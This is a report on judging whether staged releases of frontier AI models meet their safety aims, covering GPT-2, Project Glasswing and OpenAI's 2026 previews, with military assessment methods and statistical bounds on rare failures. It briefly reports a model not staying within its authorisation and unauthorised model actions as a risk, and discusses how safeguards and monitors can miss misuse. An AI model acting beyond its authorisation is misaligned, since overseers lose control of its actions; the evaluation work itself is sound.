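# Evaluating Staged Rollouts of Frontier AI Systems Against Their Safety Objectives

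## What a staged rollout is and how it has been used

A staged rollout is the release of an AI system in stages, each of which expands who can use the system or what they may do with it. Between stages, the developer can look for harm, fix safeguards that fail, or let outsiders prepare for wider release. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did the same with far stronger models that can find and exploit software security flaws with little human help.

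*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines a staged rollout as releasing a system "in stages or gradually over a predetermined amount of time", with time between stages to research potential harms and watch for malicious users. Recent announcements have given no fixed timetable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general availability "in the coming weeks". When Anthropic announced a limited release of the model Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected the work to "continue for many months" and named no final date.

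### What a stage can vary

A developer planning a stage has to settle who gets access, what the system will do for them, and how long the arrangement lasts.

The smallest group of users is the developer's own staff. Internal use counts as a stage because some harms can occur without outside users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety post published two days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, distinguishes malicious use by people from unauthorised actions by the model itself. It treats unauthorised actions as a risk during internal development as well as after release. The next group is trusted partners, which are organisations approved to use a model before its general release, followed by paying customers and the public.

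Developers can give users different functions of the same system at the same time, so an announcement that a model has been released doesn't establish which functions are available, or to whom. The version of Astra for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch, while a small group of "alpha testers" has the full set of functions, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. The two versions have different safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of a deployed model, such as a classifier that screens its output, monitoring of accounts, or vetting of users. Anthropic also sells one underlying model under two names with different safeguards. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a secondary roundup, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Claude Fable 5.2 with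 fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, open mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Developers also build separate models for restricted groups. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave one such model to selected security customers on 5 November.

Staged rollouts vary widely in length. OpenAI released successive versions of GPT-2 over nine months. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, from 26 June 2026 to 9 July, when OpenAI began opening the model to the general public (Quartz, 2026). According to Solaiman, substantial research into social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Thirteen days is probably long enough to find out whether a classifier keeps blocking ordinary programming work, but too short to detect any harm that builds up slowly.

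A leak can end a stage before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights later. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. The weights leaked after 12 days, ending the hosted-only stage. A developer can't recall weights that others have copied, but it can still restrict a hosted model by closing an account or tightening a classifier. It can also take the whole model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government directive.

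### What a rollout is for

Much of what developers publish about a new model concerns whether the model is dangerous. Judging whether a particular way of releasing it is achieving its purpose requires different evidence. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score is evidence about the model, but it does not show whether the alpha testers used their access to fix anything, or whether somebody outside the group found a way around the refusals.

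The two answers can also differ. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which roughly means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its series, even though it judged the model to fall short of Critical. It released Astra, which it judged to have reached Critical, because it considered the safeguards sufficient. A rollout can work well even when the model is very dangerous, and nobody is guaranteed to learn anything from the rollout of a harmless one.

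Staged rollouts have two kinds of safety objective. The first is to find and limit harm while the system has few users. A fault then hurts few people, and the developer can monitor use closely and fix problems before giving more people access. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for its GPT-5.6 preview, saying it wanted to see whether the safeguards limited misuse while still letting legitimate users do their normal work.

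The other objective is to give defenders time before similar capabilities spread, and Glasswing is the clearest case. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It expects other companies to catch up within "6 to 12 months" (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and says they may release their models without safeguards that prevent misuse. If defenders find and repair a flaw before then, attackers with such a model can no longer use it. The argument depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly defenders repair flaws, and outside observers have questioned both. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting release "only buys time", since Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months. It adds that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a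 repair after its release.

These objectives call for different early users. A developer looking for unexpected harm wants people who resemble the eventual public, including careless and hostile users, while one giving defenders a head start wants vetted security teams at companies that make widely used software. Those teams' good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will behave. The stages also end for different reasons. A developer can end a learning stage once it has learned enough, but a head start lasts only until a competitor or a leak gives attackers similar capabilities.

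Anthropic has tried both to give defenders access and to test safeguards, using a different model for each. It gave Mythos Preview to defenders, with no plan for general availability, and intended to test new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. Success with the Opus model would be encouraging for a public release of a Mythos-class model, though the safeguards would still have to work on a model that poses more risk.

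Some reasons for starting with a narrow release are unrelated to safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the limited release of Astra would also let the company scale up its computing capacity, because the model is very large. Forlini adds that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical revenue stream. A stage can therefore begin and end on time for reasons unrelated to harm.

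### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 produced realistic text, which raised early worries that people would use it to generate fake news. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count was then a fair guide to its ability). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May and the 774-million version in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

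Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the public stages varied the model's strength but not who could use it. OpenAI restricted access only on a second track, where four research institutions were studying the full-size model by August, before its release. OpenAI had also written a non-commercial legal agreement for this kind of sharing. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject.

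OpenAI published results in November. People in Cornell's survey gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for such uses and no actual instances of them. Solaiman and colleagues also describe the evidence of misuse as minimal.

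The finding on misuse is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had released the weights, so people could run GPT-2 on their own machines, where the company could not monitor them. It could see only what users discussed or left in the open, and it conceded that it could not know of all threats. Withholding the largest version also achieved less as the year went on. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since the summer, but it kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

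OpenAI had also not published a rule for deciding whether to release the full model. In August it said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to do so, but it did not specify what result would be enough. This fell short of an exit criterion, a condition written down in advance for moving to the next stage, holding, or withdrawing access. Without one, the credibility scores could be used to argue for either release or delay. OpenAI treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to go ahead, but a more cautious reader could have cited the larger increase from 6.07 as a reason to wait. The evidence on detection weighed against release. In August OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, and in November it said 95% was too low for a detector to be used alone. It released the model anyway,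 partly to help others work on detection.

Most of these measurements describe the model, but the staging had a broader purpose. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. None of OpenAI's five published findings measures whether society had adapted. The rollout does have a decent claim to success as a precedent. The Allen Institute for AI adopted a staged release for its own text generator, Grover, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the same magazine that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

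### How a software flaw becomes a CVE

The rollouts of 2026 largely concern software security. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the path a discovery normally follows in this field. The vendor's own staff or an external researcher finds a flaw. An external researcher reports it to the vendor, often through a bug bounty programme, which pays for each valid report, or through a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative. The vendor checks the report, writes a fix (a patch) and credits the finder in a public advisory. The flaw also receives an entry, called a CVE, in the common international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The entry gives a standard identifier, the publication date, the affected vendors, and measures of severity and type. Separate catalogues record which flaws attackers have exploited.

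Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, so finders often hold back the details until a patch exists. Anthropic did this at the Glasswing launch and instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it knew at the time. A patch protects users only once they install it, and CVE records do not show when that happens. The records also include only the flaws people chose to disclose, which are fewer than those they found. Anthropic calls any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers a "zero-day", while Mosk uses the term only for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public. Mosk's definition covers far fewer flaws and is more useful for tracking harm.

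### The rollouts of 2026

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with twelve named launch partners: Anthropic itself and eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and Mosk puts their early access in March. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a baseline (the value of a measure before the rollout, or the value it would have had if the rollout had not happened) from before this early access began.

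On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic made the selection, but the US government may have constrained it. Just Security had earlier relayed reports that the administration was fighting a plan to add 70 organisations, and Anthropic says the June expansion followed weeks of collaboration with the government and others.

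Accounts differ on who chose the customers for the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI wrote that, at the government's request, it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, says the administration approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes customer-by-customer approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have thought the government was choosing. He wrote that he had no quarrel with extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). The request came in the same month as an executive order on voluntary early access for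 the government. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. It did not say what result would end the preview, which ended when the administration approved a broad release.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Its launch text, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), offered the model first to "a limited set of organizations" and then, "over the coming days", to paying ChatGPT users and through its programming interface. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies the first group as members of Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. The alpha testers with access to Astra's strongest cyber functions include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined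 to name the organisations. It told reporters that it would widen access to these functions through a tier called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition that nobody outside the company can verify.

| Date (2026) | Rollout and stage | Who got access | Stated reason for the limit | Who chose the users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing, launch | Twelve named partners (including Anthropic) and over 40 unnamed organisations | Let defenders find and fix flaws before similar capabilities spread | Anthropic | Anthropic |
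| 2 June | Project Glasswing, expansion | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Same, with 6 to 12 months expected before rivals catch up | Anthropic, after work with partners and the US government | Anthropic |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6, preview | Roughly 20 unnamed customers | US government request; test of safeguards | OpenAI, with the administration's approval | OpenAI; Los Angeles Times |
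| 9 July | GPT-5.6, public release | General public | None | Open | Quartz |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, general version | Daybreak organisations, then paying users; refuses advanced cyber tasks | Risk of cyber misuse; computing capacity | OpenAI | Axios; Fortune |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, strongest cyber functions | Alpha testers, then Daybreak Blue | Critical cyber rating | OpenAI | OpenAI; Forlini |
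| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers of Daybreak Red, then all approved ones | Critical cyber rating | OpenAI | CNA |

In every restricted stage, a developer or a government chose the users, few of whom are publicly known. Those left out of Mythos Preview included companies under Chinese or Russian control, which Anthropic's terms already barred, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other firms' software. Just Security expresses more concern about schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences, and about European governments that have little say in who gets access.

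Five years before the 2026 rollouts, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could bring in a wider range of uses. It could also protect auditors, who may reasonably fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings about the company that grants it. None of the 2026 rollouts had such a board, though Anthropic suggested at the Glasswing launch that an independent body might in the medium term be the right home for large security projects of this kind.

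Restricted access has started to look permanent. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a standing verification programme, which covers its current and future models. The model that began Glasswing may never reach the general public, so an evaluator cannot wait for a final release before judging whether the rollout worked. OpenAI held back an update to Astra in September because the model did not stay within its authorisation as well as the company wanted, then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

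## Stating the end state and choosing measures of effectiveness

A rollout that may never end in a public release needs another definition of success. Armed forces have a similar problem because a commander has to judge an operation while it is under way, usually with poor information about the enemy. They use operation assessment (NATO prefers "operations assessment"), in which staff describe the conditions the commander wants to bring about, then work back to things they can observe.

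### How armed forces assess an operation

The current manual for five branches of the US armed forces is the ALSSA Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026). It takes its main definitions from Joint Publication 5-0, the US doctrine on planning. Planners first describe the end state, the conditions they want to hold when the operation is over. They then set objectives that serve it, the effects that would achieve each objective, and the tasks that should produce each effect. To track progress, they choose indicators, pieces of information from which staff can infer the condition of something.

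A measure of performance applies to a task and is "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed". A measure of effectiveness applies to an effect and is "an indicator used to measure change in a current system state", which staff do by comparing observations over time. In one of the manual's examples, the objective is air superiority around a capital city, the desired effect is to reduce the enemy air force there to less than 30%, and the task is to attack enemy airfields. The change in the number of sorties against those airfields is a measure of performance, and the change in how often friendly forces meet the enemy is a measure of effectiveness.

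Pilots can fly every planned sortie and still not achieve the intended effect. They may have attacked the wrong targets or hit the right ones badly, or the enemy may have found a way to carry on.

Staff should take a baseline before the operation starts, from historical records if they exist. A unit sent to secure a border after two years of attacks can use the records from that period. The ALSSA Center also wants every indicator to be relevant, observable at reasonable cost, responsive (its value changes soon enough to affect a decision) and resourced (somebody has the means to collect it). Each indicator needs a definition precise enough for different observers to get the same answer. The manual harshly criticizes indexes that weight and add up scores on scales such as one to five. A commander should doubt any number if the assessor can't say what unit it is in.

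NATO uses the same two kinds of measure. Its operation order template has an assessment annex where staff record each measure's purpose, unit, data source and reporting frequency, and the office that collects it. Britain has archived its national guidance, DCDC's *JDN 2/12 Assessment* (2012), in favour of two NATO documents, the planning doctrine AJP-5 and the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive.

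### Where the analogy fails

This report applies the method to an AI release as an illustration, and the fit is imperfect. A commander can order a unit to carry out a task, but Anthropic can only give a partner access to Mythos Preview, not order how the partner repairs what it finds. It has even less influence over a hospital that needs to install the repair. The last tasks in the plan, such as installing repairs, therefore fall to people who never agreed to it.

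A commander also has intelligence staff who watch the enemy. A developer can watch how customers use its own hosted model, but it can't watch attackers who use someone else's, and its partners may keep their flaws confidential. Military measures usually cover a definite place and period, such as enemy patrols near a city since the operation began, but flawed software may run on machines all over the world, and often nobody has a full list of them.

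The opponents differ as well. A rival developer can end the defenders' head start by releasing a model lawfully and without any hostile intent.

Commanders use an assessment to decide what to do next, while developers publish theirs for customers, regulators and investors. The ALSSA Center notes that when a military assessment becomes public, people use it to win support, which "creates pressure to tell a story in a particular way". A company selling the model under assessment faces that pressure from the start.

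### Turning the aim into an end state

The aim of a rollout like Glasswing is to secure critical software before attackers have similar models. BSA, a software industry association, supports phased rollouts of this kind and writes in *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* that they should let good actors improve security "as broadly as possible before bad actors can use the models". Neither wording is testable until an evaluator knows which software counts, how secure it must be, by what date, and what it means for attackers to "have" a model.

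An example of a testable version, for software on a published list, has a deadline of 2 December 2026. The deadline moves forward if attackers can use a comparable model without safeguards before then. By the deadline:

- For the average serious flaw that partners confirmed before 2 September, at least 90% of affected machines run a fixed version. A flaw with no fix counts as 0%.
- An outside team searches a random sample of the listed software with an equally strong model, and partners already knew of at least 90% of the serious flaws it finds.
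- Attackers have exploited no more flaws in the listed software since 2 June than they did in the same six months of 2025.

On 2 June, Anthropic estimated that competitors would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The date is six months after that, using the short end of the range to be cautious. The September cut-off leaves 91 days to report, repair and install. The percentages are only examples, and whoever runs a real rollout would have to defend their own.

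The second condition is needed because a rollout could satisfy the first by finding almost nothing. It also lets evaluators roughly estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the partners had found 80 serious flaws in the sample, and the outside team finds 50, including 40 that the partners had already found. The partners had therefore found 80% of the outside team's flaws. If their 80 flaws are also about 80% of the total, the total is about 100. The two groups have found 90 different flaws, so about ten remain. This assumes the searches are independent. Two teams testing the same model will probably find the same easy flaws, in which case more than ten remain.

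### From a flaw to a prevented attack

Six links connect giving a partner access to preventing an attack, and the table gives a measure for each. Both numerical baselines come from Just Security. They are the installation lag already mentioned and the finding that attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws. The other baselines describe records that an evaluator would have to collect, and all the thresholds are illustrative.

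| Link | Measure | Kind | Baseline | Data source | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Share of listed code searched; serious candidate flaws per million lines | Performance | Same software, year to February 2026 | Partners' search logs | 95% searched; no target for flaws |
| Confirmed | Share of candidates that a second reviewer can reproduce | Performance | Same reviewers' rate with earlier tools | Reviewers' records | 80% |
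| Reported | Share of confirmed flaws that reach the software's maintainer within 7 days | Performance | Same partners, year to February 2026 | Time-stamped reports | 97% |
| Fixed | Share of reported flaws with a tested fix within 45 days | Performance | Same maintainers, year to February 2026 | Advisories, CVE entries, code repositories | 97% |
| Fix installed | Share of affected machines with the fix 30 days after its release | Effectiveness | Weeks to months from release to installation | Update servers, network scans, surveys | 97% |
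| Attacks prevented | Number of flaws in listed software that attackers exploit | Effectiveness | Same six months of 2025; historically 5–6% of discovered flaws | Catalogues of exploited flaws, incident reports | No increase |

The baselines from partners' records stop in February 2026 because some partners had the model from March.

Writing a fix counts as performance. Effectiveness begins when users install it, because they gain nothing before then. Until they do, they may even be worse off, because attackers can study the fix to work out where the flaw was.

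The last three percentages have to be so high because the combined rate is their product. If 90% of confirmed flaws are reported in time, 90% of those are fixed in time, and 90% of machines get each fix, the combined rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. At 97% for each step, it is about 91%, which just meets the first condition of the end state. Given how long installation has usually taken, reaching 97% of machines in 30 days is a very demanding target. An evaluator who did this arithmetic at the start would probably conclude that the rollout needs an installation plan more than it needs extra partners to search for flaws.

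Seven days to report a flaw, 45 to fix it and 30 to install the fix add up to 82 days, so any flaw that partners confirm fewer than 82 days before the deadline will still be open on some machines when attackers catch up.

An evaluator cannot count prevented attacks directly but can estimate how many of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited. If partners confirm 1,000 serious flaws and the chain removes 91% of the exposure, the historical exploitation rate of 5–6% implies that roughly 46 to 55 flaws were repaired before attackers could exploit them. This estimate is too high if the model finds obscure flaws that attackers would never have noticed. It is too low if such models make exploitation possible within minutes or hours of discovery, as Just Security suggests, because the historical rate comes from a time when writing an exploit took experts considerable effort.

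### A harm-limiting example

A rollout that aims to limit harm needs a different end state. For a preview like that of GPT-5.6, the end state could require two results before general release. Outside testers who spend 500 hours trying to misuse the public version would have to complete none of 50 listed attack tasks, and the model would have to wrongly refuse fewer than 2% of ordinary security requests. The testers' success rate and the wrongful refusal rate are measures of effectiveness, while the hours of testing and the number of accounts that staff review are measures of performance. The baseline for the testers' success rate is their rate on the same tasks with the safeguards off, and the baseline for refusals is the previous public model's rate. The data would come from the testers' logs and from a random sample of real requests that security professionals have labelled by hand.

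User complaints would be an easier source of data on wrongful refusals, but a case from June shows the danger of relying on them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent requests that triggered a safeguard to a weaker model and told the user. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), it made an exception for distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Users who triggered that safeguard got the weaker model without notice, until Anthropic reversed the policy two days later after researchers objected. Because those users didn't know a safeguard had intervened, a count of complaints would have been close to zero however often the safeguard was wrong.

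### Hard cases

When Glasswing expanded in June, more people were looking at more code, so the number of flaws found should have gone up even if neither the model nor the software had changed. An evaluator can correct for this by tracking only the software that the original partners were already searching, and by dividing the number of flaws found by the amount of code searched or the hours spent searching.

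The corrected figure can still mislead. The ALSSA Center describes a unit that moves into a new area and counts the tips residents give it about enemy fighters. Tips rise as residents come to trust the unit. A later fall could mean that residents have lost that trust or that few fighters are left to report. If encounters with the enemy are also falling, the second explanation is more likely, in which case both the rise and the fall were signs of progress. The number of flaws found per million lines would probably also rise and then fall. The fall could mean that the software has fewer flaws or that partners have lost interest, and the outside team's search of a random sample can distinguish the two.

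A wider search also distorts ratios. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 known flaws one year. The next year, defenders find 3,000 flaws and attackers again exploit 50. The share exploited falls from 5% to under 2%, although users have suffered just as much. The example end state therefore uses the number of exploited flaws rather than the share.

Some targets are easy to game. If a partner earns credit for each flaw it reports, it can split one flaw into four reports. If the target is the share of confirmed flaws with a fix, the easiest way to raise it is to delay confirming the difficult flaws or to rate them as less serious. Evaluators can make both kinds of gaming harder by having someone outside the partner confirm a sample of candidate flaws and rate their severity. They should also publish the number of candidates still awaiting review.

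Deadlines for fixes can be dangerous even when results are counted honestly. Developers have to test a fix for conflicts with other software, and if they rush, the fix itself can do damage. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. A measure of speed should therefore be paired with another measure, such as the share of fixes that maintainers have to withdraw. This is particularly important for AI-written fixes, because CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites expert warnings that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases.

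**An absence of attacks may be luck.** Suppose partners repair 20 serious flaws and attackers exploit none of them. If each flaw had a 5% chance of being exploited without the repairs, there was already about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none would be, so the absence of attacks is poor evidence that the repairs made a difference. With 60 flaws, that chance falls to about 5%, which makes the evidence more persuasive, provided the flaws are independent and the historical 5% rate applies to them.

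Attackers may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or may be saving what they know for later. The ALSSA Center advises assessors to ask disconfirming questions and to test several hypotheses, including implausible ones. After a quiet six months, one such question is whether attacks also declined against software that nobody in the rollout had searched. If they did, the rollout probably wasn't the cause.

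**Another developer's release can make an end state obsolete.** In June 2026, estimates differed widely on how much time defenders had. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have lagged the best models by about eight months. The Stimson Center quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months. Counted from the Glasswing launch, these lags would put comparable open-weight models between October 2026 and January 2027. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or is likely to develop them in slightly less than a year. If China already had them, the goal of protecting software before any hostile state had such a model was already out of reach when the rollout began.

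The example deadline therefore depends on an event as well as a date, and the event needs a definition. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor, and evaluators could disagree about whether that meant attackers "had" the model. A workable definition might require either an open-weight model of comparable skill or evidence that a hostile group has had sustained access.

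When the event happens, evaluators should record each measure's value that day. Partners may afterward want a new end state, such as installing fixes faster than attackers can exploit the flaws. The ALSSA Center expects assessment plans to change with conditions. But a developer that misses its target has an obvious motive to adopt a new one, so it should keep publishing the old series alongside the new.

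### Whose safety counts

The example end state is an average across all affected machines, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that partners and their customers run 90% of the affected machines, and that 97% of those machines get a fix in time but only 40% of the others do. The overall figure is 91%, so the rollout passes. Supporters and critics of limited access disagree about whether it should.

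BSA would give the strongest tools to "the most capable and impactful cybersecurity defenders" first. Ee and Kraprayoon have reservations about managed access but make much the same case for firms with wide reach, arguing that a cloud or security provider that improves its own product protects many customers at once. On this view, the main measures are the length of the head start and the number of machines that partners' products protect. A 91% average would be a good result, although BSA's phrase "as broadly as possible" suggests that the remaining 9% still matters. BSA also asks for a transparent process with defined criteria, which an evaluator can check by looking for published selection rules.

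Critics care more about that tenth. Just Security's concern for schools, hospitals and utilities suggests measuring the gap between partners and everyone else, here 57 percentage points, and whether it is growing. Just Security adds that organisations without access may move to services run by the few companies that have it. That could make those organisations safer and improve the average, but fewer companies would then be responsible for everyone's security. None of the six links would measure this concentration, so an evaluator who takes the objection seriously needs separate measures, such as the share of hospitals that depend on the same few providers, or the number of countries whose defenders have direct access.

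The Stimson Center argues more broadly that restricting models concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies and draws money and attention away from patching and resilience. Restriction seems to concentrate power almost by definition, since somebody has to choose who gets access. The evidence that it diverts money and attention is thinner. The article cites a proposed $700 million cut to the budget of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but doesn't show that limits on models caused the cut. A fair test would compare what governments and partners spent on repair before and after the restriction. The article also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so it differs from supporters largely on how long the restriction should last. Evaluators could therefore measure how long each restriction continues after its stated reason has expired.

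Ee and Kraprayoon hold a third position. They proposed small coalitions of developers and major software defenders in 2025, a year before Glasswing, and they think a head start is useful. But they argue that defenders will waste it without three steps: triage, to decide which defenders need help first; translation, to turn a model into tools that a water utility can run; and distribution of those tools. They compare this to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which gave the country two years that it didn't use to vaccinate enough of its elderly.

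The time calculation for the chain supports them. A hospital that takes 180 days to install a fix needs 232 days including reporting and repair, but the window from 2 June to 2 December is only 183 days. Even if a partner finds a flaw on the first day, the hospital won't be safe by the deadline, and giving the model to more partners won't change that. Only faster installation or a tool that shields the hospital in the meantime would help.

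On the third view, therefore, the most important measures are those at the end of the chain and in the organisations that are worst at patching. An evaluator would report installation separately for energy, water, transport and communications, which Ee and Kraprayoon put first among civilian sectors, and would count the operators with staff able to supervise a new tool. Spending is another possible measure of performance. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with a full-scale digital copy of one hospital's systems for testing them. CSIS agrees that access helps defenders when they combine it with rapid prioritisation and effective repair, but cautions that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. A count of tools delivered would therefore be weak evidence until operators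 had used them on live systems and installation times had fallen.

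## How much a small early stage can prove

In the earlier example of a harm-limiting preview, the safeguards passed only if outside testers completed none of 50 listed attack tasks. Even if the testers complete none, the safeguards could still fail on almost 6% of similar tasks, because a failure rate of 5.8% produces no failures in 50 attempts about one time in twenty. Any early stage without failures leaves some failure rate that it can't rule out, and that rate is higher when the stage is smaller.

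### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one use of a model ends in a serious event. Assume that p is the same for every use and that uses are independent. The chance of seeing no event in n uses is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

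Suppose a stage has 100,000 uses and no serious event. The upper bound on the rate of serious events is then 3 per 100,000. If the public version will handle 100 million uses a day, that rate would produce 3,000 serious events a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the stage's results can't rule out 3,000 a day. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take 300 million uses without a serious event, which is three days of public traffic.

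The Wald interval, the margin-of-error formula in most introductory textbooks, hides this problem. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out that it shows zero uncertainty when a test has produced no failures. That paper instead uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which for a stage with no events is the solution of the equation above. The exact method also covers stages with events, giving a bound of about 4.7/n for one event and about 6.3/n for two.

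### The comparison with driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

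That calculation is the easier case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the fleet could drive those in two months.

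AI models accumulate uses far faster than cars accumulate miles. At 100 million uses a day, a model would reach 275 million in less than three days. But the developer would have to release the model widely to collect the evidence that would justify a wide release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) makes a similar point about driverless cars, whose safety may be impossible to gauge accurately until a great many are on the road.

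The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a mailing-list post quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones 2025), though he considers RAND's inference correct. But developers usually want to change the system during an early stage, since fixing faulty safeguards is part of the purpose. Strictly, each change restarts the count unless the developer can show that it made nothing worse. A developer that introduces a new classifier every week may therefore learn a great deal and still have only a week of clean record.

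### Events that nobody notices

A developer can count only the events it notices. If monitoring catches a share d of all events, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). In the illustrative stage, catching half doubles the bound to 6 per 100,000, or 6,000 events a day after general release. Catching a tenth raises it to 30,000 a day.

The developer therefore has to measure d, for example by having staff plant realistic cases of misuse and counting how many the monitors catch. Small samples are a problem here too. If the monitors catch all 20 planted cases, this shows only that d is at least 86%, and only for the kinds of misuse that staff thought to plant.

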